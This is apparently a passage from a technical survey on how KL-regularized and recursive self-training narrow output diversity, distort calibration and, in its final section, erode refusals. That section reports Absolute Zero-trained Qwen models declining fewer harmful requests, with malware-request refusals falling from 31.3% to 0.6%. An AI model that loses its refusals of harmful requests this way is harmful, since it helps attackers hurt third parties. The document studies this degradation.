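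The first term doesn't depend on *π*. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when *π* equals *π*\*, so *π*\* maximizes *J*. The earlier example with answers A, B and C used the same formula, but its rewards came from agreement.

### Equal and unequal rewards

Dividing one answer's optimal probability by another's removes *Z*:

*π*\*(*y*₁) / *π*\*(*y*₂) = [*π*_ref(*y*₁) / *π*_ref(*y*₂)] × exp[(*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂)) / *β*].

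GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to explain why trained models lose variety.

Two answers that earn the same reward keep their original proportions whatever the value of *β*, because the exponential equals 1. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 59% of the time, another correct answer 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and a weak penalty, the optimal model gives the two correct answers about 98.3% and 1.7% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want every good answer to have a high probability.

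However, the rare answer is now more likely than before training. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the optimum raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so pass@*k* can fall on a question only if training has missed the optimum.

Unequal rewards have a much larger effect. When two answers' rewards differ by 0.1, optimization multiplies the probability of the higher-reward answer relative to the other by 2.7 at *β* = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at *β* = 0.01. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is about 10⁴³.

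*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer keeps a nonzero probability. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition, but in practice the model would never produce an answer that rare.

### When each round's model becomes the next reference

Suppose two acceptable answers start with probabilities of 30% and 70% and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, with *β* = 0.1. The table shows the first answer's probability if training reaches the optimum in every round.

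| Round | Reference reset to the latest model | Original reference kept |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% |
| 5 | 98% | 54% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 54% |

Each reset lets the reward multiply the odds by 2.7 again. After *n* rounds, the result is the same as one round with a penalty of *β*/*n*, so five rounds at 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.02, even though each round seems cautious. The second answer almost disappears, although its reward is only slightly lower.

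If both answers earned a reward of 1.0, they would stay at 30% and 70% through any number of resets. In this idealized setting, recursion reduces variety among acceptable answers only when their rewards differ. A reward model that scores essays will almost always give two acceptable essays different scores, whereas a checker that marks final answers right or wrong gives all correct answers the same score.

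Keeping the original reference has a drawback too, because it limits how far accuracy can rise. If a model is right 10% of the time, rewards are 0 or 1, and *β* = 1, its accuracy can never exceed 23%. If the reference is reset after every round, accuracy rises to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94% over five rounds.

In practice, many developers don't hold the model close to a fixed reference. According to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies the online *RLHF Book*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the model learn. More recent methods limit how far the model moves from the version that generated the training samples. Because that version changes as the model trains, the limit restrains each step but not the total change, as in the reset column.

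### Is reverse KL the cause?

KL divergence can compare a model with a target distribution in two directions. Reverse KL, *D*(model‖target), is large when the model often produces outputs that are unlikely under the target. Forward KL, *D*(target‖model), is large when the model misses outputs that the target includes. If we fit a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks, minimizing reverse KL tends to place the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both peaks and the gap between them. Researchers therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering.

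The second formula for *J* shows that training with the usual penalty minimizes the reverse KL from the model to *π*\*. Several papers attribute the loss of variety to this, including Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. A bell curve settles on one peak because it can't have two, but a model that can represent the target exactly reaches zero divergence in either direction. The result then depends on the target. In the example above, the target gives the first answer 54% after one round and 98% after five, so minimizing forward KL to that target would give the same result.

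Reversing the direction of the penalty in *J* is a different change, because it changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum becomes

*π*\*(*y*) = *β* *π*_ref(*y*) / (Λ − *R*(*y*)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities total 100%. Equally rewarded answers still keep their original proportions. For the same two answers, with no resets, the lower-scoring one ends up with these probabilities:

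| *β* | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 0.001 | practically zero | 0.7% |

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on the penalty's strength and the sizes of the rewards. The table supports this at *β* = 0.1, where the penalty's direction hardly matters. With weaker penalties, both directions concentrate the model, but the forward penalty leaves the second answer common enough to appear in samples.

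The direction matters more when the model is limited. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model sees only the previous token, so it can't see the first token when it writes the last. It therefore can't represent the ideal distribution, which spreads its probability over all nine valid sequences.

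With the usual penalty at *β* = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three sequences that each repeat a single token. At *β* = 0.1, it put 97% on just one. From the strongest penalty to the weakest, entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The ideal distribution has an entropy of 2.0 nats.

Dymetman attributes this collapse to reverse KL and notes that the same model can stay much closer to the ideal distribution when it minimizes forward KL. But the forward-KL version wrote valid sequences only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training. This small model couldn't be both varied and reliable, so the direction of the KL divergence determined which quality it lost. A larger model that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed when the penalty was weak, because training reached a narrow solution first.

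Experiments with language models don't consistently favour either direction of KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked better, but it compared the model with a distribution derived from the model's own current probabilities instead of a fixed reference.

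Minimizing reverse KL may also help a model keep older skills. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this can shift the model's behaviour on the new task without changing its other behaviour. Fine-tuning on fixed examples, which minimizes forward KL, can instead draw probability away from older skills.

### Why training can go past the optimum

In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run with ordinary KL penalties ended with the model producing only one number. That number was usually 1, which the model already preferred before this training.

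The formula for the optimum doesn't fully explain this. Both numbers earn the same reward, so they should keep their original proportions. A run that ends with only 2s cannot have reached the optimum, because the reference model assigns 1 a higher probability than 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one explanation. They study ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward, where the odds between answers *i* and *j* change at the rate

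d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

Here *p* is an answer's probability and *a* is its reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same *a*, but the more common one has a larger *p*, so its lead grows.

For example, suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong answer starts at 40%. Under this equation, the correct answers reach about 88% and 11% by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. At the KL-regularized optimum with the same accuracy, they would be at 66% and 33%.

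Sinha and colleagues' theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that maximizing average reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration method or KL penalty. Multiplying every answer's probability by exp(*R*/*β*) and rescaling also raises the average reward, but keeps the ratio between the two correct answers at 2 to 1. The drift comes from how ordinary gradient steps change the probabilities, and a KL penalty pulls the proportions back toward the reference model's. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because *a* approaches zero.

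Random sampling can further reduce the variety of a model's answers. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a small transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. The variety of its routes kept falling even after it solved every training problem. They prove that, with a reward of 1 for correct routes and 0 for others, this training is equivalent to fine-tuning on the model's own correct routes. Once every route is correct, the reward no longer filters anything out, so the model trains on all of its own output and can lose rare routes by chance. GRPO avoids this loss because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero. In their analysis, a KL penalty preserved more variety but reduced accuracy somewhat.

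Penalties for wrong answers can narrow the output too. *Anchored Policy Optimization* describes a cycle in which rewards fix the model on one strategy, and penalties for mistakes strengthen whichever strategy is already dominant. According to its lay summary, a suppressed solution can never return. It still has a small probability in principle, but the model can't be rewarded for a solution it never writes.

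### How much variety trained models lose

Training with an external check often improves pass@1 more than pass@*k*. Li, Zhou and colleagues report that pass@*k* frequently gets worse even as pass@1 improves. Because this training includes an external check, the lack of one can't be the general explanation for this pattern.

HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid solutions, measures coverage more directly. One task shows the model a structure's top view and asks for three-dimensional structures that would produce it. Sinha and colleagues measured the share of valid solutions each trained model found with the same number of samples. The model trained with GRPO found 32% on this task, 16% on a task about causes and effects, and 9.5% on one about logical rules. They don't report the untrained model's coverage, so these figures don't show how much of it training removed.

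The loss of variety can be small in open-ended conversation. GX-Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, with scores from an outside reward model. The average number of functionally distinct responses fell from 4.01 to 3.96, a difference well within the margin of error. Two other measures moved in opposite directions: variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497.

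### When concentration is useful

If a question has one correct answer, spreading probability over other answers only adds errors. A model that always answers 17 × 24 with 408 has very low entropy, and nothing is wrong with that. Most people also see only one response to a question, so they benefit from a higher pass@1 even if pass@100 falls.

This argument applies less well to tasks such as writing stories, proposing scientific hypotheses or designing molecules, where people want several good options. It also weakens when an external check can identify the best of many attempts. A proof checker can find one valid proof among 100 attempts, but only if the model still writes one.

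Self-play adds another reason to keep variety, because in later rounds the model learns only from what it writes at that point. In the example with resets, after five rounds the second answer has a 12% chance of appearing among eight samples, and after ten rounds the chance is less than 0.1%. If that answer represents a method that later problems require, training will rarely have an example of the method to reward.

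### Rewards that preserve variety

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target itself with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the answers that score above a threshold, they choose the one most likely under the reference model, *z*. Every other good answer *y* then receives the reward

*R*(*z*) + *β* [log *π*_ref(*z*) − log *π*_ref(*y*)].

This bonus exactly cancels the effect of the reference model's unequal probabilities. If the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, with *β* = 0.1, the rarer answer's reward is about 1.085 instead of 1, and the optimal policy gives each answer a probability of 50%.

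In the test with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. On chat prompts, MARA with a forward KL penalty produced 4.62 distinct responses, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, and scored 1.60 on a second reward model, compared with 1.32. But its responses were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the answer's frequency in the group, a method they call inverse probability scaling. Suppose six of eight samples give one correct answer and two give another. The scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4, so GRPO makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. The update stops when both are equally common. If the answers have different rewards, the optimal policy gives each one a probability proportional to its reward.

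The table shows the share of valid solutions found on HypoSpace. FlowRL is an earlier method that also tries to match probabilities to rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, although the 43.9% comes from the best of 15 combinations of settings. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, all above GRPO. FlowRL's results show that training a model toward a varied distribution doesn't guarantee that it will reach one.

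The method needs a way to tell when two outputs are the same answer. That is easy for final numbers, but eight essays will almost always be eight different texts. Each essay then has the same frequency, so the scaling has no effect unless someone first groups essays with similar content.

Distribution matching compares probabilities within a group of samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, by Li and colleagues, introduces DMPO, which adds a loss term to GRPO. The term penalizes the squared difference between the model's relative probabilities for the samples and a set of targets. Each sample's target is proportional to exp(*r*/*α*), where *r* is its reward. With *α* = 1, in a group of two correct and two wrong answers, each correct answer gets a target of about 37% and each wrong one about 13%. The term therefore also keeps some probability on wrong answers, which GRPO has to reduce.

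Li and colleagues tested DMPO on hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored its solutions relative to those of a conventional solver. On problems presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO alone and 38.5% for matching alone. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO. These scores measure solution quality, so they are only indirect evidence of variety. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, which Li and colleagues interpret as more confident execution of logical steps.

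*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, a 2026 paper that Dymetman co-wrote, instead starts from the original model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. It uses a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL to control the balance between accuracy and variety. The method achieved the best coverage of the methods compared on a benchmark of formal proofs.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that keeps variety available without requiring it in every response. MoDA trains Qwen3-8B to respond under six numbered roles, with prompts as simple as "You are role 3". A response earns a diversity reward for differing from the most similar response by another role, but only if its quality exceeds a threshold based on the original model's responses to the same prompt. Penalties discourage shortcuts such as switching languages or writing excessively long responses.

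When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. Some of this difference may come from the role prompts. The trained model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, measured with extended reasoning switched off, also rose by 10.3 percentage points. Without a role in the prompt, the model gives an ordinary single response, so a developer can include roles to get variety when writing new tasks and omit them to get one reliable answer when solving tasks.

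Methods that favour rare answers depend more on an accurate check. Suppose seven of eight samples give the correct answer and the eighth gives a wrong answer that the checker mistakenly approves. All eight rewards are equal, so ordinary GRPO makes no change. If rewards are instead scaled inversely to how common each answer is, with no limit on the weights, the wrong answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each correct one about −0.4, so a single checking error pushes the model toward the mistake.

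## What repeated self-training does to calibration

In a calibrated model, confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Optimization can leave a model with nearly all its probability on one answer. This can do harm when the answer is wrong, because people tend to trust confident answers. A model can lose calibration while its accuracy stays the same, and ordinary benchmark scores won't reveal the loss.

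### Overall confidence and discrimination

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence and compare the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has 95% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 55% confidence in the other 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. The first bin is off by 20 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

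A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for identifying wrong answers. If it gives every answer 67% confidence and gets 67% of them right, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Telling them apart requires discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model in this example scores 0.5 because all its answers tie.

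A single number, the temperature, can often correct a model's overall confidence. A language model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 before the conversion makes the probabilities less extreme. If the questions in the example have two options each, a temperature of 2.68 turns 95% into 75% and 55% into 52%. The ECE falls from 0.12 to about 0.01, but the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. With more than two options, a temperature can reorder some answers, but it can't generally repair a bad ranking.

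### Five rounds on trivia questions

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque used this distinction in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* to study a loop with no reward and no filter. They had Qwen3-1.7B, with extended reasoning switched off, answer 3,000 trivia questions in at most 32 tokens each, then fine-tuned it on its own answers for two epochs. The new model answered the same questions in the next round. They tested every model on 600 multiple-choice questions from another source and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. They ran the loop with three random seeds.

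The untrained model was right 57.3% of the time with an average confidence of 96.3%. Its confidence had little room to rise, and any change that lowered it would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore first calibrated the model by choosing a temperature (about 10.5) using half of the test questions. They kept that temperature fixed and used the other half to measure how far average confidence moved away from accuracy.

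| Measure | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) | about 0 | 0.049 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, while the model became about five points more confident than its accuracy justified. The drop in the last row is eight more errors among 120 answers, with a spread of about three percentage points between seeds. Average precision, a related measure that gives the most weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741 on average, with a clear drop in every seed. The ranking therefore got worse among the most confident answers, which people are least likely to double-check.

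ECE barely reflected any of this. After five rounds it was 0.090 with the original temperature, and refitting the temperature on labelled questions lowered it only to 0.089. With 300 questions split evenly into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.06 to 0.07 by chance, which can hide a shift of this size. Sumit and colleagues originally set out to test whether calibration degrades before accuracy. One seed supported that hypothesis, and the other two were inconclusive.

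### Why a model's own samples should not sharpen it

Fine-tuning on an answer *y* moves the weights *θ* in the direction that raises log *p*(*y*). If the model draws *y* from exactly its own distribution *p*, the average direction is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses the fact that ∇log *p* equals ∇*p*/*p*. The last holds because probabilities total 1 whatever the weights are.

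Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 80% and answer B 20%. Training on A pushes A's score up by 0.2 units, which is one minus A's probability. Training on B pushes A's score down by 0.8 units. A turns up 80% of the time and B 20%, so the average push on A's score is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

This result covers only the average update from the current weights. Individual samples still move the model, and their effects can accumulate, as when a rare bird disappears from a finite sample. But these effects don't systematically raise the model's confidence, so if it sharpens quickly in every round, some other part of the training must be responsible.

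### How repetition and truncation sharpen the model

The loop departed from exact sampling in two ways. The first was truncation. Developers often use top-*p* sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total a set value, here 95%, and discards the rest. A model that gives token A 96% and token B 4% then always writes A, so every training example pushes A's probability up. The most likely token alone reached the 95% cutoff at 73% of sampling steps at the start of the loop and at 90% after five rounds, because the model had become sharper.

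The second was repeated training on the same answers. After the first pass over an answer, the model already gives it a higher probability, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the model's distribution. As an extreme example, suppose a model gives A 80% and B 20% on each of 100 questions and writes one answer to each, producing about 80 As and 20 Bs. If training fits these answers perfectly, the model becomes certain of the answer it wrote to each question. The overall share of As is the same as before, but on about 20 questions the model is now certain of B, to which it had given a probability of only 20%.

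Sumit and colleagues removed each cause in turn and measured how much entropy the model's own answers kept from one round to the next.

| Training in each round | Sampling | Entropy kept per round | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | Truncated | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes | Exact | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over half of the answers | Truncated | 88.1% | 3 |
| One pass | Truncated | 94.4% | 3 |
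| One pass | Exact | 100.3% | 1 |

The model lost 60% of its entropy in four rounds of the standard loop, but none in a single pass over exact samples, as the derivation predicts. Two passes over half the answers sharpened the model more than one pass over all of them, even though both take the same number of training steps. The amount of training therefore can't explain the whole effect of repetition.

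But keeping entropy flat did not keep the model calibrated. The run in the last row ended 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test. The derivation concerns the answers the model writes during training, while the test used different questions in a different format. Sumit and colleagues suggest that fitting tokens the model already predicts confidently raises its confidence, and fitting tokens it is unsure about lowers it.

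In this experiment, most of the growing overconfidence comes from ordinary training settings that a developer can change at no cost. Recursion alone doesn't account for it, and neither does a faulty reward, since there was none.

### Remedies that hold confidence and remedies that improve ranking

The researchers also tested several remedies from earlier work:

- Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens that the model already predicts with more than 90% confidence.
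- An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability.
- Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − *p*)^*γ*, where *p* is the token's probability. With *γ* = 2, a token at 90% gets 1% of its normal weight.
- Reference data replaces half of the model's answers with the correct answers from the dataset.

The table shows results after five rounds, averaged over three seeds. Drift is measured from the calibrated starting point, and positive values mean overconfidence. The last column gives ECE after recalibration without new labels.

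| Change to the loop | Drift | AUROC | ECE, original temperature | ECE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
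| 50% reference data | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Training for one pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus kept the model close to calibrated but didn't clearly improve its ranking. Focal loss and two samples per question improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. Focal loss may help simply because it makes the model train less on its own answers. Its advantage over two passes on half the data was 0.022, too small to distinguish from chance with three seeds.

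Reference data, the standard defence against model collapse, overshot the most, leaving average confidence 19 points below accuracy. Without the initial calibration, reference data would have looked like a success, because it lowered the raw ECE of a badly overconfident model by 0.072. In the single test of confidence filtering, the model ended up 4.6 points overconfident, whereas training on a random half of the answers left it almost calibrated.

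Further training on human data can disturb calibration more than training on the model's own answers does. Training Qwen3-8B only on reference answers raised its expected calibration error (ECE) under the original temperature to 0.247. After self-training, its ECE was 0.086 in one run and 0.088 in another.

### Recalibration without new labels

Most of these shifts are in overall confidence, so a new temperature can undo them. Fitting a temperature normally requires labelled questions, but Sumit and colleagues chose the one at which the model's average entropy on unlabelled test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model.

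For every remedy except label smoothing, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE after refitting with labels. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward less extreme probabilities, was run with only one seed. On the 8B model trained on reference answers, recalibration lowered ECE from 0.247 to 0.057. Recalibrating after training with focal loss also preserved its better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.699 for recalibrated standard training.

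The method still needs labels once, to calibrate the starting model. It also assumes that the right level of uncertainty doesn't change, which was reasonable here because accuracy stayed near 57%. But self-play is supposed to raise accuracy, and if accuracy rose to 80%, restoring the old entropy would probably leave the model underconfident.

These results may not carry over to larger models that write long chains of reasoning. The remedies were compared on one small model with very short training answers, and 11 of the 19 versions of the loop were run with only one seed. The loop also had no reward that could make the model better at the task.

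### Repeated prompting

An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is often cited as evidence that self-improvement makes models overconfident. It tested Llama-2-7B-chat and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. In most experiments, the model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer and revised it, over several rounds. The paper reports that expected calibration error (ECE) rose over the rounds and that high-confidence answers became less accurate.

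But prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so these rounds are not generations of training. The study also includes fine-tuning, but on a dataset of corrections from earlier work, not on each model's own successive outputs. This fine-tuning improved accuracy and ECE for Llama-2 and worsened both for the reasoning model. These results can't show what recursive training does to calibration.

Huang and colleagues also compared three ways of adding temperature calibration, but they contradict themselves about which works best. In the abstract they favour calibrating after every round, but in the introduction and conclusion they favour calibrating once, after all the rounds. The detailed results support calibrating once at the end, since ECE stayed relatively high with calibration in every round. Calibrating at the beginning worked poorly for ECE because later revisions shifted the model's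 confidence again.

Newer models' calibration can also shift through prompting alone. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compares independent repetitions of a question with conversations that build on the model's earlier answers. GPT-5.2's ECE nearly doubled to 0.629 by the fifth turn of these conversations, but generally fell with independent repetition. Anyone measuring calibration across training rounds therefore needs to keep the prompt and conversation history the same.

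### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write an answer and a confidence *q*, and used the reward

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

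Some scoring rules lack this second property. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model sometimes lacked the information it needed.

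| Training | Accuracy | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training in the middle row used true answers, yet calibration still got worse on the other datasets. The reward of 1 for a correct answer is the same for a lucky guess and a well-founded answer. With 63% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, this model must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Even a perfect external check on answers doesn't keep calibration from getting worse unless the reward also scores confidence.

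The Brier term doesn't always work this well. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), rewards of this kind improved ECE but lowered AUROC during training. The models also stated few distinct confidence values for each question. GRPO learns by comparing samples, so if every sample states 90%, it has no better value to reinforce. This may explain a failed attempt with Qwen3-14B in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), where average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Those runs had little tuning, however.

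### Confidence when the labels come from votes

Computing the Brier term requires *c*, which marks whether an answer is correct. A loop without an external check has to substitute its own label for *c*, such as one based on the majority vote.

Majority-vote training raises a model's confidence. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on AMC problems, and its confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose until about step 100. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Agreement among its samples rose much faster with majority labels than with true answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement peaked, ending at 22%. The paper doesn't report expected calibration error, but if a model's samples all agreed on every problem and 22% of its answers were right, treating agreement as confidence would overstate accuracy by 78 percentage points.

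In *Test-Time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced true answers in the Brier reward with majority votes. They compared this with a softer target, the share of samples that give the same answer. If 10 of 32 samples agree on an answer, its target confidence is 31%, whether or not it won the vote. The table gives ECE for Qwen3-8B, trained and tested on the same unlabelled questions.

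| Test | Before training | Majority vote as the label | Share of samples as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 0.338 | 0.249 | 0.168 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.753 | 0.450 | 0.120 |
| Natural Questions | 0.873 | 0.751 | 0.190 |

Majority labels work worst on Natural Questions, where accuracy is only about 15%, because training on them makes the model certain of whichever answer wins the vote. Qwen3-4B's ECE on this test was 0.859 before training and barely lower, at 0.836, afterward. The softer target works much better, but it still isn't the probability of being right. After training with it, the 8B model's average confidence on Natural Questions was 34%, more than twice its accuracy.

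The softer target also rises as training makes the samples agree, so the model can still collapse onto a wrong answer with nearly 100% confidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the shares from a stored record of the original model's answers and update that record by only 1% after each pass through the data. After ten passes, the original answers still make up about 90% of the record.

A theorem in the same paper bounds the difference between this training objective and the ideal one by 2*ε*, where *ε* is the average gap between an answer's share of the samples and its true probability of being correct. The bound is weak for questions the model consistently gets wrong, because *ε* is large there.

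Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, also use a frozen copy of the model. They ask it whether an answer is true and compare the result with its verdicts on alternative answers to estimate confidence. Small updates then move the model's stated confidence toward that estimate. For Llama-3.2-3B, ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.050 over 2,000 questions. The researchers chose four small models whose true-or-false judgments were already better calibrated than their stated confidence, so the method may not help models without that advantage.

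Filtering can remove the examples a model needs to learn to express low confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answers a question. The planned version filtered out low-confidence examples and failed because the remaining targets were too similar. In a single run without the filter, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.774.

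Rewarding confidence has not always made calibration worse. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports better calibration and no loss of accuracy with a reward based on the model's own token-level confidence. Its experiments used arithmetic word problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science. Confident answers may usually be right on such questions. That would fit the finding of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that intrinsic rewards help when a model's initial confidence matches correctness.

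### Saying "I don't know"

Models can also express uncertainty in words or decline to answer. No published study appears to have measured how often they do so over successive generations of self-training. Sumit and colleagues used a prompt that allowed expressions of uncertainty but didn't count them.

Their account of truncation suggests that expressions of uncertainty could disappear quickly. If a model starts its reply with a definite answer 96% of the time and with "I don't know" 4% of the time, top-*p* sampling at 95% removes "I don't know", so the next model never sees an example of it. The opposite could happen on questions where "I don't know" is already the most common reply, because a majority vote would reward it.

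The closest measurements compare models trained with different rewards, not successive generations. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers and no penalty for abstaining. With a high penalty instead of none, wrong answers fell from 48.4% to 7.8% and abstentions rose from 0% to 70.3%. Correct answers therefore fell from about half to at most 22%. Rewards can teach a model to abstain, but these rewards depended on knowing which answers were wrong.

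## What repeated self-training does to refusals

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help breaking into someone's account. Self-play on mathematics or code rarely includes such requests, so nothing in the loop rewards the model for declining them. Three studies measured whether models keep declining them, and all three found that refusals became less common. The studies used different models and training methods, and the drops in refusals probably don't share one cause.

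The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a fixed test set that a model declines. Some tests instead measure a safe rate, the share of answers that a judge model doesn't classify as harmful. The two rates can differ because a confused or useless answer counts as safe even though it isn't a refusal.

### Absolute Zero models before and after training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared four models that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Absolute Zero against the Qwen2.5 models they started from. In Absolute Zero, a model writes its own coding tasks and Python checks the answers. The table shows safe rates for the first three tests and, for the last, the refusal rate for requests to write malicious software. Only the coding models were given the last test.

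| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% to 59.5% | 59.0% to 56.3% | 75.4% to 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% to 57.0% | 70.3% to 58.7% | 78.2% to 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% to 63.5% | 70.0% to 59.3% | 82.1% to 72.7% | 31.3% to 0.6% |
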